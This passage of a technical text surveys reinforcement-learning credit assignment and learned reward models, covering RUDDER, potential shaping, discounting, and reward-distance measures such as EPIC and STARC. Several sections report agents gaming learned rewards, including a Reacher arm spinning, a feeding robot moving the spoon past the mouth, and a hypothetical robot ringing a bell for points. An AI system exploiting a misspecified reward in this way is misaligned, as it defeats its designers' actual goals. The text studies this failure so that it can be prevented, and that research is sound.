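Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks, each designed to expose a weakness in an existing approach:

- *Grid World* tests temporal-difference learning. The agent can defuse a bomb, which earns 1,000 points at the end of the episode with probability one half. On the way, every step towards the bomb costs a little and every step away earns a little.
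- *The Choice* tests Monte Carlo learning. Only the agent's first decision matters, but a long series of random events then adds to or subtracts from the score.
- *Trace-Back* tests potential shaping, which adds changes in some function of the state to the original reward. The right first two moves lose 50 points immediately and earn 150 at the end of 20 moves. Any other opening earns 50 points immediately, and the remaining 18 moves have no effect on the score.

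The experiments measured how many episodes an agent needed to reach 90% of the best possible expected score. RUDDER needed fewer than every competitor on all three tasks, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. These results support the theory, but the tasks were built around the weaknesses of other methods, so they cannot show how often the advantage would matter elsewhere.

The larger test used 52 Atari games. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. RUDDER used the PPO settings that the researchers had tuned for the baseline, and each method had three runs per game. The researchers measured learning speed by the average score over training, which was higher for RUDDER in 32 games and for PPO in 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score in 29 games and PPO in 23.

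Those overall counts are weak evidence. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would give RUDDER at least 29 wins about a quarter of the time, and at least 32 about 6% of the time. The differences in individual games were often large, though:

| Game | Final score, PPO | Final score, PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
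| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

The researchers highlighted the first four games because their rewards are delayed. In Bowling, the points come only after the turn, and RUDDER moved them to the actions that steered the ball. In Seaquest, RUDDER rewarded surfacing for oxygen. The researchers attributed many of the failures to the LSTM, including explaining away in Double Dunk and spurious rewards in Hero.

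To save computation, the LSTM in the Atari version worked on stretches of 512 steps, so it could not move a reward further back than that. When a stretch ended before the game did, the method used PPO's value estimate in place of the rest of the score.

RUDDER is well suited to tasks where a few events change the expected score. In the locomotion tasks that Ren and colleagues used, nearly every stride earns some reward, and their smoothed regression generally learned faster than RUDDER.

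### Learning from a few demonstrations

An LSTM needs many examples, including some with high scores. In a hard task, an agent may take far too long to find high-scoring ones. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins share.

The method starts with a few successful demonstrations and groups their state changes into a small number of event types, such as taking a key. It then lines up the demonstrations so that matching events fall in the same position. Rare events count for more. An event that makes up 2% of the demonstrations adds 1/0.02 = 50 to the alignment score when it matches, while one that makes up half of them adds only 2. The alignment produces a profile of the strategy the demonstrations share.

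As the agent acts, a program measures how well its episode so far matches the profile. Each step's reward is the change in this match, rescaled so that the demonstrations earn their true average score. Unlike the Atari version of RUDDER, this method includes the closing correction in its formula, so an episode's rewards always add up to its real score.

In a simple task where the agent must collect a key and then open a chest, Patil and colleagues trained both methods on 2, 5 or 10 episodes. They counted an important event as detected if its reward was above the average for the episode. On average, alignment detected 96% of these events and the LSTM detected 46%. In Minecraft, the alignment method sometimes mined a diamond, which requires a long chain of earlier achievements.

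Alignment needs so little data because it assumes that the demonstrations all follow the same strategy. The match measures how closely an agent follows that strategy, and only indirectly how likely it is to score well. If every demonstrator took the key, an agent that reached the treasure through an open window would get little reward along the way. The correction at the end would still bring its total reward up to the full score, but the agent would have to learn the window route from a delayed reward.

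### Causes, skill and luck

The prediction can change for reasons other than the agent's action. Suppose a lift arrives unusually quickly, and the delivery robot's predicted score rises by half a point. The robot's action at that moment gets the half point. Over many shifts these errors average out, because fast lifts don't coincide with any particular action more than others, but they add noise. A predictor fitted to limited data can also reward things that accompany success without causing it, like the light switch that Qu and colleagues describe.

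One response is to learn the causal structure of the task. Generative Return Decomposition, which Yudi Zhang and others proposed in 2023, learns the per-step rewards together with which parts of the state and action influence the reward and which influence the next state. The policy then uses only the relevant parts of the state. The method assumes that the score is a sum of rewards that each depend on the current state and action. It also needs the relevant causes to be in the recorded state. If nobody recorded the robot's battery charge, the method could not identify it as the cause of a rescue.

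A more direct approach is to rerun the episode with different actions. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replace some of the actions with new choices from the agent's policy and simulate what would have happened. Wherever the rerun has the same state and action as the original, it reuses the original outcome, so the same lift arrives at the same time. Once the rerun diverges, the simulator draws new outcomes.

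An action's credit is the average difference that replacing it makes across reruns in which different sets of other actions are also replaced. This average is the *Shapley value*, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. If success requires both taking the key and opening the door, and the replacement actions always fail, each gets half the credit.

The credits add up to the original score minus the score of a rerun with every action replaced. If a shift scores 3 and the rerun scores 2, the credits total 1. Because the total differs from the original score, strict return-equivalence does not apply.

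Li and colleagues instead argue that the credits lead to the same expected policy update as the score. Actions are chosen anew in the fully replaced rerun, so its score does not show whether the original choices were good, and subtracting it does not change the average update. This reasoning works if every action receives the summed credits of the whole episode, but it does not establish their stronger claim that the update is the same when each action receives only its own credit.

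Their experiments compared the method with ten others, including RUDDER. In one 100-step task, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Without added noise, several older methods did as well or better. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to rewards of at most 1, the new method beat all of them.

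In another task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting a smaller immediate reward. Every run started with one perfect episode in memory. Only the new method combined with replay of the episodes where actions mattered most kept working on chains longer than 10 steps. But it used 16 reruns per episode, so although it needed fewer episodes, it did not need less simulation overall.

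The method requires a simulator that can return to earlier states, which rules out most physical robots and human users. It also assumes that chance events at different steps are independent. A fault that slowed every lift for the rest of the day would violate that assumption unless the state recorded the fault. Li and colleagues have tested the method only on small tasks and leave Atari and simulated robots to future work.

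Even with a perfect simulator, the credit depends on what the replacement actions are. In a 13-step version of the key-and-door task, Li and colleagues compared the agent with one that acted at random, and all the steps received similar credit. When they instead compared it with an agent that could navigate but ignored walls and doors, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway.

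The explanatory world models of Corcoll and colleagues use a language model's general knowledge, rather than simulation, to explain each outcome. The explanations do not depend on the size of the reward, so designers can reuse them after changing the reward for an achievement.

Each episode keeps its original total, so RUDDER's theorem applies if the agent does not discount. A false explanation of the score can then slow learning but cannot change which policies are best. In practice, the policy optimiser may discount the redistributed rewards, in which case a false explanation can also change which policies are best.

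The credit also depends on what counts as a good explanation. Corcoll and colleagues tried six prompts on recorded video recommendations. One was about whether the outcome would have been less expected without a given event, and another was about broad patterns in a user's behaviour. The prompt about broad patterns most improved the recommender's ability to tell liked videos from skipped ones, but it barely changed how well the recommender ranked the best candidates. The prompt about removing events affected the ranking more.

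To learn faster, the method has to assume that the language model identifies the real causes. It never tests an explanation by changing an action and observing the result. It performed best in two games that resemble Minecraft and Little Alchemy 2, which are popular enough that the language model had probably learned their rules in training. The model's explanations could be much less reliable in an unfamiliar task.

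## What episode scores determine, and what they leave open

Some of the failures so far come from having too few scores. But even if the score really were a sum of per-step rewards, and the designers knew the exact score of every possible episode, they could not work out the reward for each step. Any reward that fitted all the scores would still lead to the best policy, provided that the agent pursued the same total in the same environment.

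### Moving reward between steps

Suppose the delivery robot starts each shift empty and earns 1 point for each parcel it hands over. A different reward could give 1 point for loading a parcel and nothing for handing it over, then subtract 1 point at the end of the shift for each parcel still aboard. A robot that loads six parcels and delivers four gets 6 − 2 = 4 points, the same as under the original reward. The two rewards give the same total for every possible shift, so no one could tell them apart from the scores alone, however many there were.

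This is an example of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to each state and adds the change in potential to each step's reward:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 without discounting. In the example, the potential is the number of parcels aboard. Loading a parcel raises it by 1, and delivering one lowers it by 1, which cancels the point for the delivery. The potential must be 0 at the start and end of the shift, so the last step subtracts a point for each undelivered parcel.

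In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved that if two rewards give every possible episode exactly the same return, they can differ only by potential shaping that is zero at the start and by arbitrary changes to the rewards for steps the agent can never reach. Their theorem covers endless episodes with a discount. The proof is simpler for episodes that end and have no discount.

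Let d be the difference between the two rewards on a single step. Both rewards have the same total over every complete episode, so d adds up to 0 over each one.

Now take a state s that the agent can reach by two paths. From s, it can continue to the end in the same way whichever path it took. This gives two complete episodes, and d adds up to 0 over each. The episodes are identical after s, so d must have the same sum over both paths to s.

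That sum, Φ(s), is 0 at the start, before anything has accumulated, and 0 at the end, because d adds up to 0 over the whole episode. A step from s to s′ changes the sum from Φ(s) to Φ(s′), so d on that step is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

The proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects the rest of the episode. If every shift ends after 200 steps, for example, the state must include the time, because a robot that reaches the charger late has fewer steps left.

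If every episode's score is known, all the rewards that fit the scores have the same best policies, because they are strictly return-equivalent. In practice, many episodes have no score, which is a separate problem. Skalse and colleagues say that a use of the reward tolerates uncertainty about it if every remaining candidate gives the same answer. Finding the best policy for the same total in the same environment tolerates potential shaping, but other uses may not.

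### When the agent discounts

Suppose an agent can choose between two four-step routes with scores of 10 and 8. A reward model could fit both scores perfectly by paying for the better route at the end and for the worse route at the beginning:

| Route | Learned step rewards | Total | Value at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 7.29 |
| Worse | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 |

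An agent that discounts by 0.9 per step takes the worse route. If the model had split each score evenly over the four steps, the routes would have been worth 8.60 and 6.88, and the agent would have chosen the better one. Both reward models fit the episode scores with zero error.

A discount factor above about 0.93 would also have fixed the choice. But if the routes were 1,000 steps long, with the rewards still on the last and first steps, the factor would have to be above 0.9997. At 0.99, a reward on step 1,000 counts for less than 1/20,000 as much as the same reward on step 1.

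Researchers commonly fit a reward model to undiscounted scores and then train the policy with a discount, as Ren and colleagues do. The mismatch matters little if rewards arrive evenly, as they do for a running robot, and the penalty on uneven rewards in randomized return decomposition probably helps. A more flexible reward model has no such protection. Researchers also often tune the discount factor like any other training setting. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tuned it along with the learning rate and other settings when they trained policies on learned rewards in a lunar-landing task.

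*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves a related theorem about inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour. If rewards that differ by potential shaping at one discount factor fit the data equally well, the data isn't enough to guarantee finding the best policies at any other discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The theorem doesn't directly cover episode scores, because scores rule out shaping that changes the total, but the same thing happens with scores in the case of the two routes.

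Skalse and Abate found this surprising because people usually choose the discount factor "in a somewhat arbitrary way". They did not work out how much harm a small error in the factor would do, though they expect the resulting policies to be similar.

As an exception, they argue that the discount factor does not affect which policies are best if only one transition in the whole task earns a reward. This can fail when the faster route is riskier. Suppose a shortcut reaches the reward in one step half the time and otherwise never, while a safe route always takes ten steps. The safe route is worth more at a discount factor of 0.99 (0.90 versus 0.50), but the shortcut is worth more at 0.9 (0.45 versus 0.35).

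One remedy is to train without a discount, but many algorithms are less stable without one. Another is to fit the *discounted* sum of the learned rewards to the score, so that the agent's discounted return equals the score. However, the reward model must then inflate late rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to assign about 23,000 points to a single point earned on step 1,000, and it would need to know the step number.

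### When the environment changes

Designers often learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another, such as a real building. Potential shaping is still harmless if the discount stays the same and the new environment changes only how likely the familiar steps are. The added terms still cancel along every path, whether a lift arrives 50% or 90% of the time.

A learned reward can be wrong about steps that never happened in training. Suppose the robot's loader always worked in the old building, and the reward model learned to give 1 point for the action of loading a parcel and nothing for handing it over. A reward for hand-overs would have fitted every score from the old building equally well. In the new building, the loader sometimes jams. The robot still earns a point each time it tries to load, even though no parcel comes aboard, so it can keep collecting points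 at a jammed loader, while a reward for hand-overs would give it none.

If the reward also depended on the next state, the model could distinguish a jam from a successful load, but the training scores would still not determine the reward for a jam.

Skalse and colleagues proved a more drastic result for data that reveals only the *average* reward of an action. For every action whose outcome probabilities change in a new environment, the old data is consistent with any average reward there. For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for those states have the same average as rewards of 100 and −98. If the first state becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 80.2.

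The theorem requires the reward to depend on the next state, because otherwise no reward could be shifted between outcomes. It applies to data such as action values or an expert's choices. Exact episode scores avoid most of the problem, because episodes that reach different next states are scored separately. For exact scores, the theorem seems to matter only where the new environment allows transitions that were impossible in the old one.

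### When people only say which episode is better

Designers often have comparisons between episodes instead of scores. If people always choose the episode with the higher total reward, designers can learn from these choices how the episodes rank, but not how far apart the totals are.

The gaps between episode totals matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three episodes have true totals of 0, 6 and 10, and learned totals of 0, 4 and 10. The order is right, so the learned reward is consistent with every comparison. But suppose the agent has to choose between a certain 6 and a coin toss between 0 and 10. The certain 6 is better, since the coin toss averages 5. Under the learned reward, the certain option is worth only 4 and the coin toss is still worth 5, so the agent takes the gamble.

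Comparisons between episodes can provide more information when people sometimes make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the better episode 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher, and 98% of the time if it scores 4 points higher. With unlimited comparisons, the error rate therefore determines the gap in score. Skalse and colleagues proved that such comparisons determine the reward almost as well as exact scores do, leaving open only a constant added to every total, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

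Comparisons of short clips can reveal even more. If a person could compare a single step with an empty clip, the odds of preferring the step would give its reward directly. Comparisons of clips of every length, including empty ones, would determine the reward of every possible step, leaving no room for potential shaping.

These results depend on people making errors exactly as the formula predicts. If a rater makes most mistakes when tired, the error rate reflects tiredness more than the size of the gap. Researchers can instead ask people to choose between gambles, such as a guaranteed 6 and a coin toss between 0 and 10. Consistent answers to enough such questions determine the gaps up to a common scale, even if people make no mistakes.

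### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure how much they differ, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the best policy. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

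Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and checking how well the policy performs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* why this test can mislead. Poor performance may be due to the training algorithm, and a policy may perform well even if the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, even though the user prefers B.

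Their alternative, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), compares the rewards directly. It first removes any potential shaping by converting each reward r to a standard form:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. Suppose shaping has raised the potential of s by 1. That lowers the reward for every step out of s by 1. The average of those rewards also falls by 1, so subtracting it cancels the change. The term for s′ does the same for the next state, and the last term removes any constant.

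The second stage measures the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

With a discount factor of 1 in this formula, EPIC gives a distance of zero between any two rewards that differ only by undiscounted shaping, even if one of them would make a discounting agent take the worse route. Detecting that problem in rewards learned from episode scores requires using the discount factor from training.

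Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a moving point has to get around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards by several methods, trained new policies on them, and repeated the training in a second maze with the wall in a different position. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
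| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true step rewards | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of clips | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Imitation of an expert, reward on states | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Imitation of an expert, reward on states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", designed to fool the measure | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separated the good learned rewards from the bad ones, even for the changed maze. The two imitation methods each train a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of about −5. Only training new policies from scratch revealed that the rewards were bad.

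The Mirage reward matches the true one except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The table's distances use transitions from an agent moving at random, which rarely reaches that spot. When Gleave and colleagues mixed in transitions from an expert, the distance for Mirage rose to 0.40.

They also proved an upper limit on *regret*, the true return lost by using the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

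regret ≤ 16 K ‖r‖ D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, ‖r‖ measures the typical size of the true rewards, and K measures how much more often some transition occurs under the two best policies than in the comparison set. The limit goes to zero as D does, but it can be very loose. If every true reward is 1 or −1, the limit is informative only when D is below 1/(8K). On a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 40,000 with uniform sampling, so D would have to be below about 0.000003. The experiments are better evidence than this limit that moderately small distances are useful.

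Later measures address specific weaknesses. EPIC draws s and s′ independently, so it often evaluates the reward model on impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward can be inaccurate on these transitions because its training data didn't include them. The paper's measure, DARD, uses the environment's own transitions in the conversion.

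STARC goes further by making the distance zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. One version replaces each reward with how much better an action is than the average behaviour of a fixed policy. STARC distance also bounds regret, the true return lost by switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly. If the distance is small, no such switch can lose much, and if it is large, at least one loses a lot. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards, so it gives no such guarantee relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve.

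The STARC paper compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for STARC, against 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, STARC ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, but gave a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0. The paper attributes this error to sampling noise that the calculation always counts as positive.

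STARC also compares rewards within a single environment, so two rewards at a distance of zero can have different optimal policies if the environment changes. For this reason, EPIC is designed to leave out how the environment works.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a simpler measure, TAC, based on how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories. TAC doesn't require training policies, which was impractical in the environments studied. But a ranking ignores the gaps between totals, so two rewards that give the same three trajectories totals of 0, 6, 10 and 0, 4, 10 would get a perfect score.

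All of these measures require a true reward for comparison, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another and trusting the largest group that agrees. But rewards learned from the same scores could easily share the same mistake.

### Combining kinds of feedback

Adding another kind of feedback can rule out some of the rewards that scores allow. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that two sources together always determine more about the reward than either does alone, if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. Exact scores and the values of individual actions are one such pair, because action values rule out potential shaping and scores show how an action's reward differs between outcomes.

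Adding another kind of feedback may help little within one environment, because most kinds leave similar questions about the reward unanswered. Collecting the same feedback in several environments may help more. For example, if the loader jams in one building, scores from that building would show that loading attempts are worth nothing in themselves.

Baur and colleagues tested combinations of four kinds of feedback:

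- choices between two clips;
- demonstrations by an expert;
- ratings of clips on a five-point scale;
- signals from a supervisor who stops the agent when it has done badly for too long.

MAVRL trains one reward model on all four kinds of feedback. A separate formula for each kind gives the probability that a person would provide that feedback under a particular reward. Training looks for a reward that makes all the feedback likely, so no one has to choose by hand how much weight each kind gets. The model also estimates its own uncertainty.

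The results on three small grid tasks depend heavily on how much feedback the method receives. In the main experiment, the combined model got the full amount of every kind: 64 choices, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 stop signals. In a second experiment, every model got 64 pieces of feedback in total. The table shows the returns of the resulting policies, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is one trained on the true reward:

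| Task | Best single kind, full amount | All four, full amounts | Best single kind, 64 in total | All four, 64 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 84 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Sparse | 95 | 100 | 70 | 53 |
| Trap | 78 | 95 | 75 | 46 |

With the same total amount of feedback, using all four kinds together was no better than the best single kind on Cliff and worse on the other two tasks. Much of the gain in the main experiment therefore seems to come from having more data. This is consistent with the theorem on combining sources, which assumes unlimited data. When the total is fixed, using more kinds of feedback leaves less data of each kind.

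A well-chosen pair of feedback types did better, with demonstrations and ratings together scoring 99 on Cliff and 88 on Sparse from 64 pieces of feedback in total. In Baur and colleagues' example maps of learned rewards, demonstrations gave precise estimates along the expert's route but little information about the rest of the grid, while ratings reliably identified the goal. These different strengths probably explain why the two work well together.

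Baur and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance to the true reward. On Cliff, the combined model with full amounts of feedback produced a policy as good as one trained on the true reward, but its average distance was 0.48, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.54. On Trap with 64 pieces of feedback in total, the combined model had the smallest distance of any combination, also 0.48, but its policy scored 46, while choices alone gave a distance of 0.63 and a policy that scored 75. On these tasks, neither the distance nor the policy's score could reliably substitute for the other.

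Baur and colleagues also changed the environments after learning the rewards, then trained new policies on the old rewards. When they made the agent's movements more random on the grids, the combined rewards held up better than rewards learned from a single kind of feedback. When they made gravity and wind stronger in the lunar-landing task, rewards learned from demonstrations alone did better than the combined rewards.

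The researchers simulated all the feedback, so the formulas described the simulated people well unless the researchers deliberately corrupted the feedback. When they corrupted the choices, ratings or stop signals on Cliff and Sparse, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance. Corrupting the demonstrations reduced this to 38% on Cliff and 50% on Sparse, about as low as corrupting all four kinds of feedback at once.

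## Rewards fitted to too narrow a range of episodes

If designers knew the score of every possible episode, any per-step reward that fitted the scores would lead to the best policy, as long as the agent did not discount. In practice, they have scores only for the episodes somebody has run. If two things always happen together in those episodes, as parcels and mail-room visits did, the agent may learn to do only the wrong one.

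### The robot and the bell

Suppose the delivery robot rings a bell whenever it hands over a parcel, and the dispatcher's score is simply the number of parcels. The robot can deliver at most three parcels per shift, and the records contain three shifts:

| Parcels | Rings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

A reward model that assigns one reward per parcel and another per ring fits all three scores exactly if the two rewards add up to 1. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared rewards assigns 0.5 to each. Under this model, a robot that stands still and rings 20 times has a learned return of 10, although its score would be 0. The best shift with one ring per parcel has three parcels and three rings, and its learned return is only 3.

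For any exact fit, the error in the predicted score is the reward per ring multiplied by the excess of rings over parcels. This error is zero in every recorded shift, so testing the model on more shifts of the same kind would not reveal it. But training favours the behaviour with the highest predicted total, which means shifts with many more rings than parcels, where the error is largest. Even a reward of 0.02 per ring would cause trouble in a 200-step shift, because 200 rings would add 4 points to the predicted score.

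Now suppose the dispatcher watches a shift in which the robot rings 20 times and delivers nothing, and scores it 0. The only rewards that fit all four scores are 1 for a parcel and 0 for a ring, so adding this one episode corrects the model.

The robot's exploit is also very informative about the reward per ring. If the dispatcher's new score were off by half a point, the reward per ring would be off by half a point after a shift with one ring and no parcels, but by only 0.025 after a shift with 20 rings and no parcels. This depends on the dispatcher scoring the new shift correctly.

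### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Neural networks can make the same mistake even when the records contain some episodes that would separate the two explanations. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the cause instead of the cause itself. The main experiments used three simulated robots: the Reacher arm, one that feeds a person with a spoon, and one that scratches an itch on a person's arm.

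The researchers first trained a good policy on each task's true reward. They then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to produce episodes ranging from excellent to useless. For every pair of episodes, a program picked the one with the higher true return. The largest dataset had 52,326 comparisons, but these came from only 324 episodes. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained a new policy on the model's output for a million steps.

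On pairs of new episodes generated in the same way, the reward models picked the better one 93% to 98% of the time. The policies trained on them were nevertheless very bad:

| Task | Policy trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
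| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy had a higher learned return than the good one, so the fault was in the learned reward, not in the policy's training.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the recorded episodes, fast joint movement coincided slightly more often with high rewards, so the model learned to add a small reward for speed. Spinning produced speeds far beyond any in the records, which made that reward large.

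In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction rather than bringing it closer to the mouth. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the person's head.

More comparisons helped in some tasks. In feeding, the success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but in scratching it never exceeded about 1%. In HalfCheetah, the larger datasets gave a roughly correct reward. The researchers attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

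Tien and colleagues then looked at what makes the confusion worse:

- *Distractor features* are inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as Reacher's joint speeds. The more of them the researchers removed from Reacher's input, the better the policy became. Removing them did not help in feeding, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does use.
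- *Noise in the comparisons* left test accuracy high but made the policies much worse. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.
- *Partial observation* means that the reward model can't see something that matters. When the researchers hid the food from the model in the feeding task, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward, not for doing the task.

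The result on noise is surprising because one of the simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With unlimited comparisons, how often such a rater errs shows how far apart the totals are, but with limited comparisons the errors evidently did more harm than good.

EPIC distances show why test accuracy missed the problem. In one version of the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy comparisons was closer to the true reward on the recorded behaviour than the one learned from perfect comparisons (0.136 versus 0.165). On the behaviour that appeared during policy training, it was farther from the true reward (0.164 versus 0.130).

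Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this problem an *error-regret mismatch*, in which the reward model has a low error on its data but the resulting policy loses a lot of true return. They prove that a low enough test error rules out a large loss of return, but how low it must be depends on the data. Suppose the delivery robot's model still gives half a point per ring, and one test shift in 10,000 consists of 20 rings and no parcels. The model is wrong by 10 points on that shift and right on all the others, so its average error is 0.001, but training will still lead the robot to ring the bell.

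### Choosing which episodes to compare

Sometimes the records contain episodes that would distinguish the goal from a feature that usually accompanies it, but too few of them have labels. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to study this. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water usually means success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

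The researchers limited low-scoring episodes to 10% of the data, as might happen where failures are expensive. Their method, IMPEC, tracks the reward model's uncertainty and picks the episode whose ranking would reduce it most. It then places that episode in a ranked list by comparing it with others. The list provides further comparisons without additional queries, because an episode that beats the fifth-best must also beat the sixth.

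IMPEC had the highest average return on five of the six tasks. In one test, 2 of its 25 runs failed, compared with 6 of 25 for standard training, but this is only weak evidence of an improvement (p = 0.08). Standard training needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300. IMPEC collected no new episodes, so it can help only if some existing ones show calm water away from the goal.

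### From comparisons to scores

These experiments used comparisons, so their success rates do not apply directly to rewards fitted to numerical scores, but the same basic failure can occur. If the spoon stays in front of the face in every episode, its position and its distance from the mouth predict exactly the same scores. Hiding the food would also be a problem, because a reward model cannot reward anything missing from its input.

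Exact scores can make better use of rare exceptions than comparisons between shifts can. Suppose the records include one shift with one parcel, two rings and a score of 1. From this score and the other shifts, we can deduce that a ring is worth nothing. Knowing only that the three-parcel shift ranked higher would not show this, because that shift has more parcels and more rings.

The findings on noise carry over least well. If the errors in the scores are unrelated to the robot's behaviour, least squares averages them out as the data grows. Errors in the inputs are more dangerous. Suppose the robot's log occasionally misses a parcel but counts every ring. The only reward that fits every score then gives 1 point per ring and nothing per logged parcel, and adding more shifts of the same kind leads to the same reward.

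*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a similar effect with simulated text. The length of a response had no effect on its rating, but the reward model had only a noisy measurement of the content. Least squares gave length a weight of about 0.53. A second method, which first removed the part of the data that length could predict, gave length a weight of about zero.

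*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that separates the factors that determine the reward from those that don't, such as length or style, and filters out those that don't. But if parcels and rings always occur together in the data, no method can learn from the data alone which of them to filter out. Someone has to supply that knowledge or run new episodes in which one occurs without the other.

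### Measuring what the records cover

Efroni and colleagues worked out how far to trust a reward fitted by least squares. Let x list how often each kind of step occurs in an episode, so the best honest shift is x = (3, 3) and the ringing shift is x = (0, 20). With high probability, the error in the predicted score of x is at most a slowly growing factor times

u(x) = √(xᵀA⁻¹x), where A = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ

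Here x₁ to xₙ are the recorded episodes, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large rewards. Each recorded episode makes A larger in its own direction, so u(x) is small when x resembles a combination of recorded episodes and large otherwise.

For the three recorded shifts, with λ and the factor both set to 1 for simplicity, the numbers are:

| Shift | Predicted score | Uncertainty u(x) | Highest plausible score | Lowest plausible score |
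|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 parcels, 3 rings | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| No parcels, 20 rings | 9.7 | 14.4 | 24.0 | −4.7 |

Ringing has the highest predicted score, but the prediction is so uncertain that the true score could easily be far below that of the honest shift. If the designer can't collect new episodes, the agent should choose the shift with the highest value in the last column, which is the honest one. If the designer can get new scores, the agent should try the shift with the highest plausible score and learn from the result.

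### Learning from a fixed set of episodes

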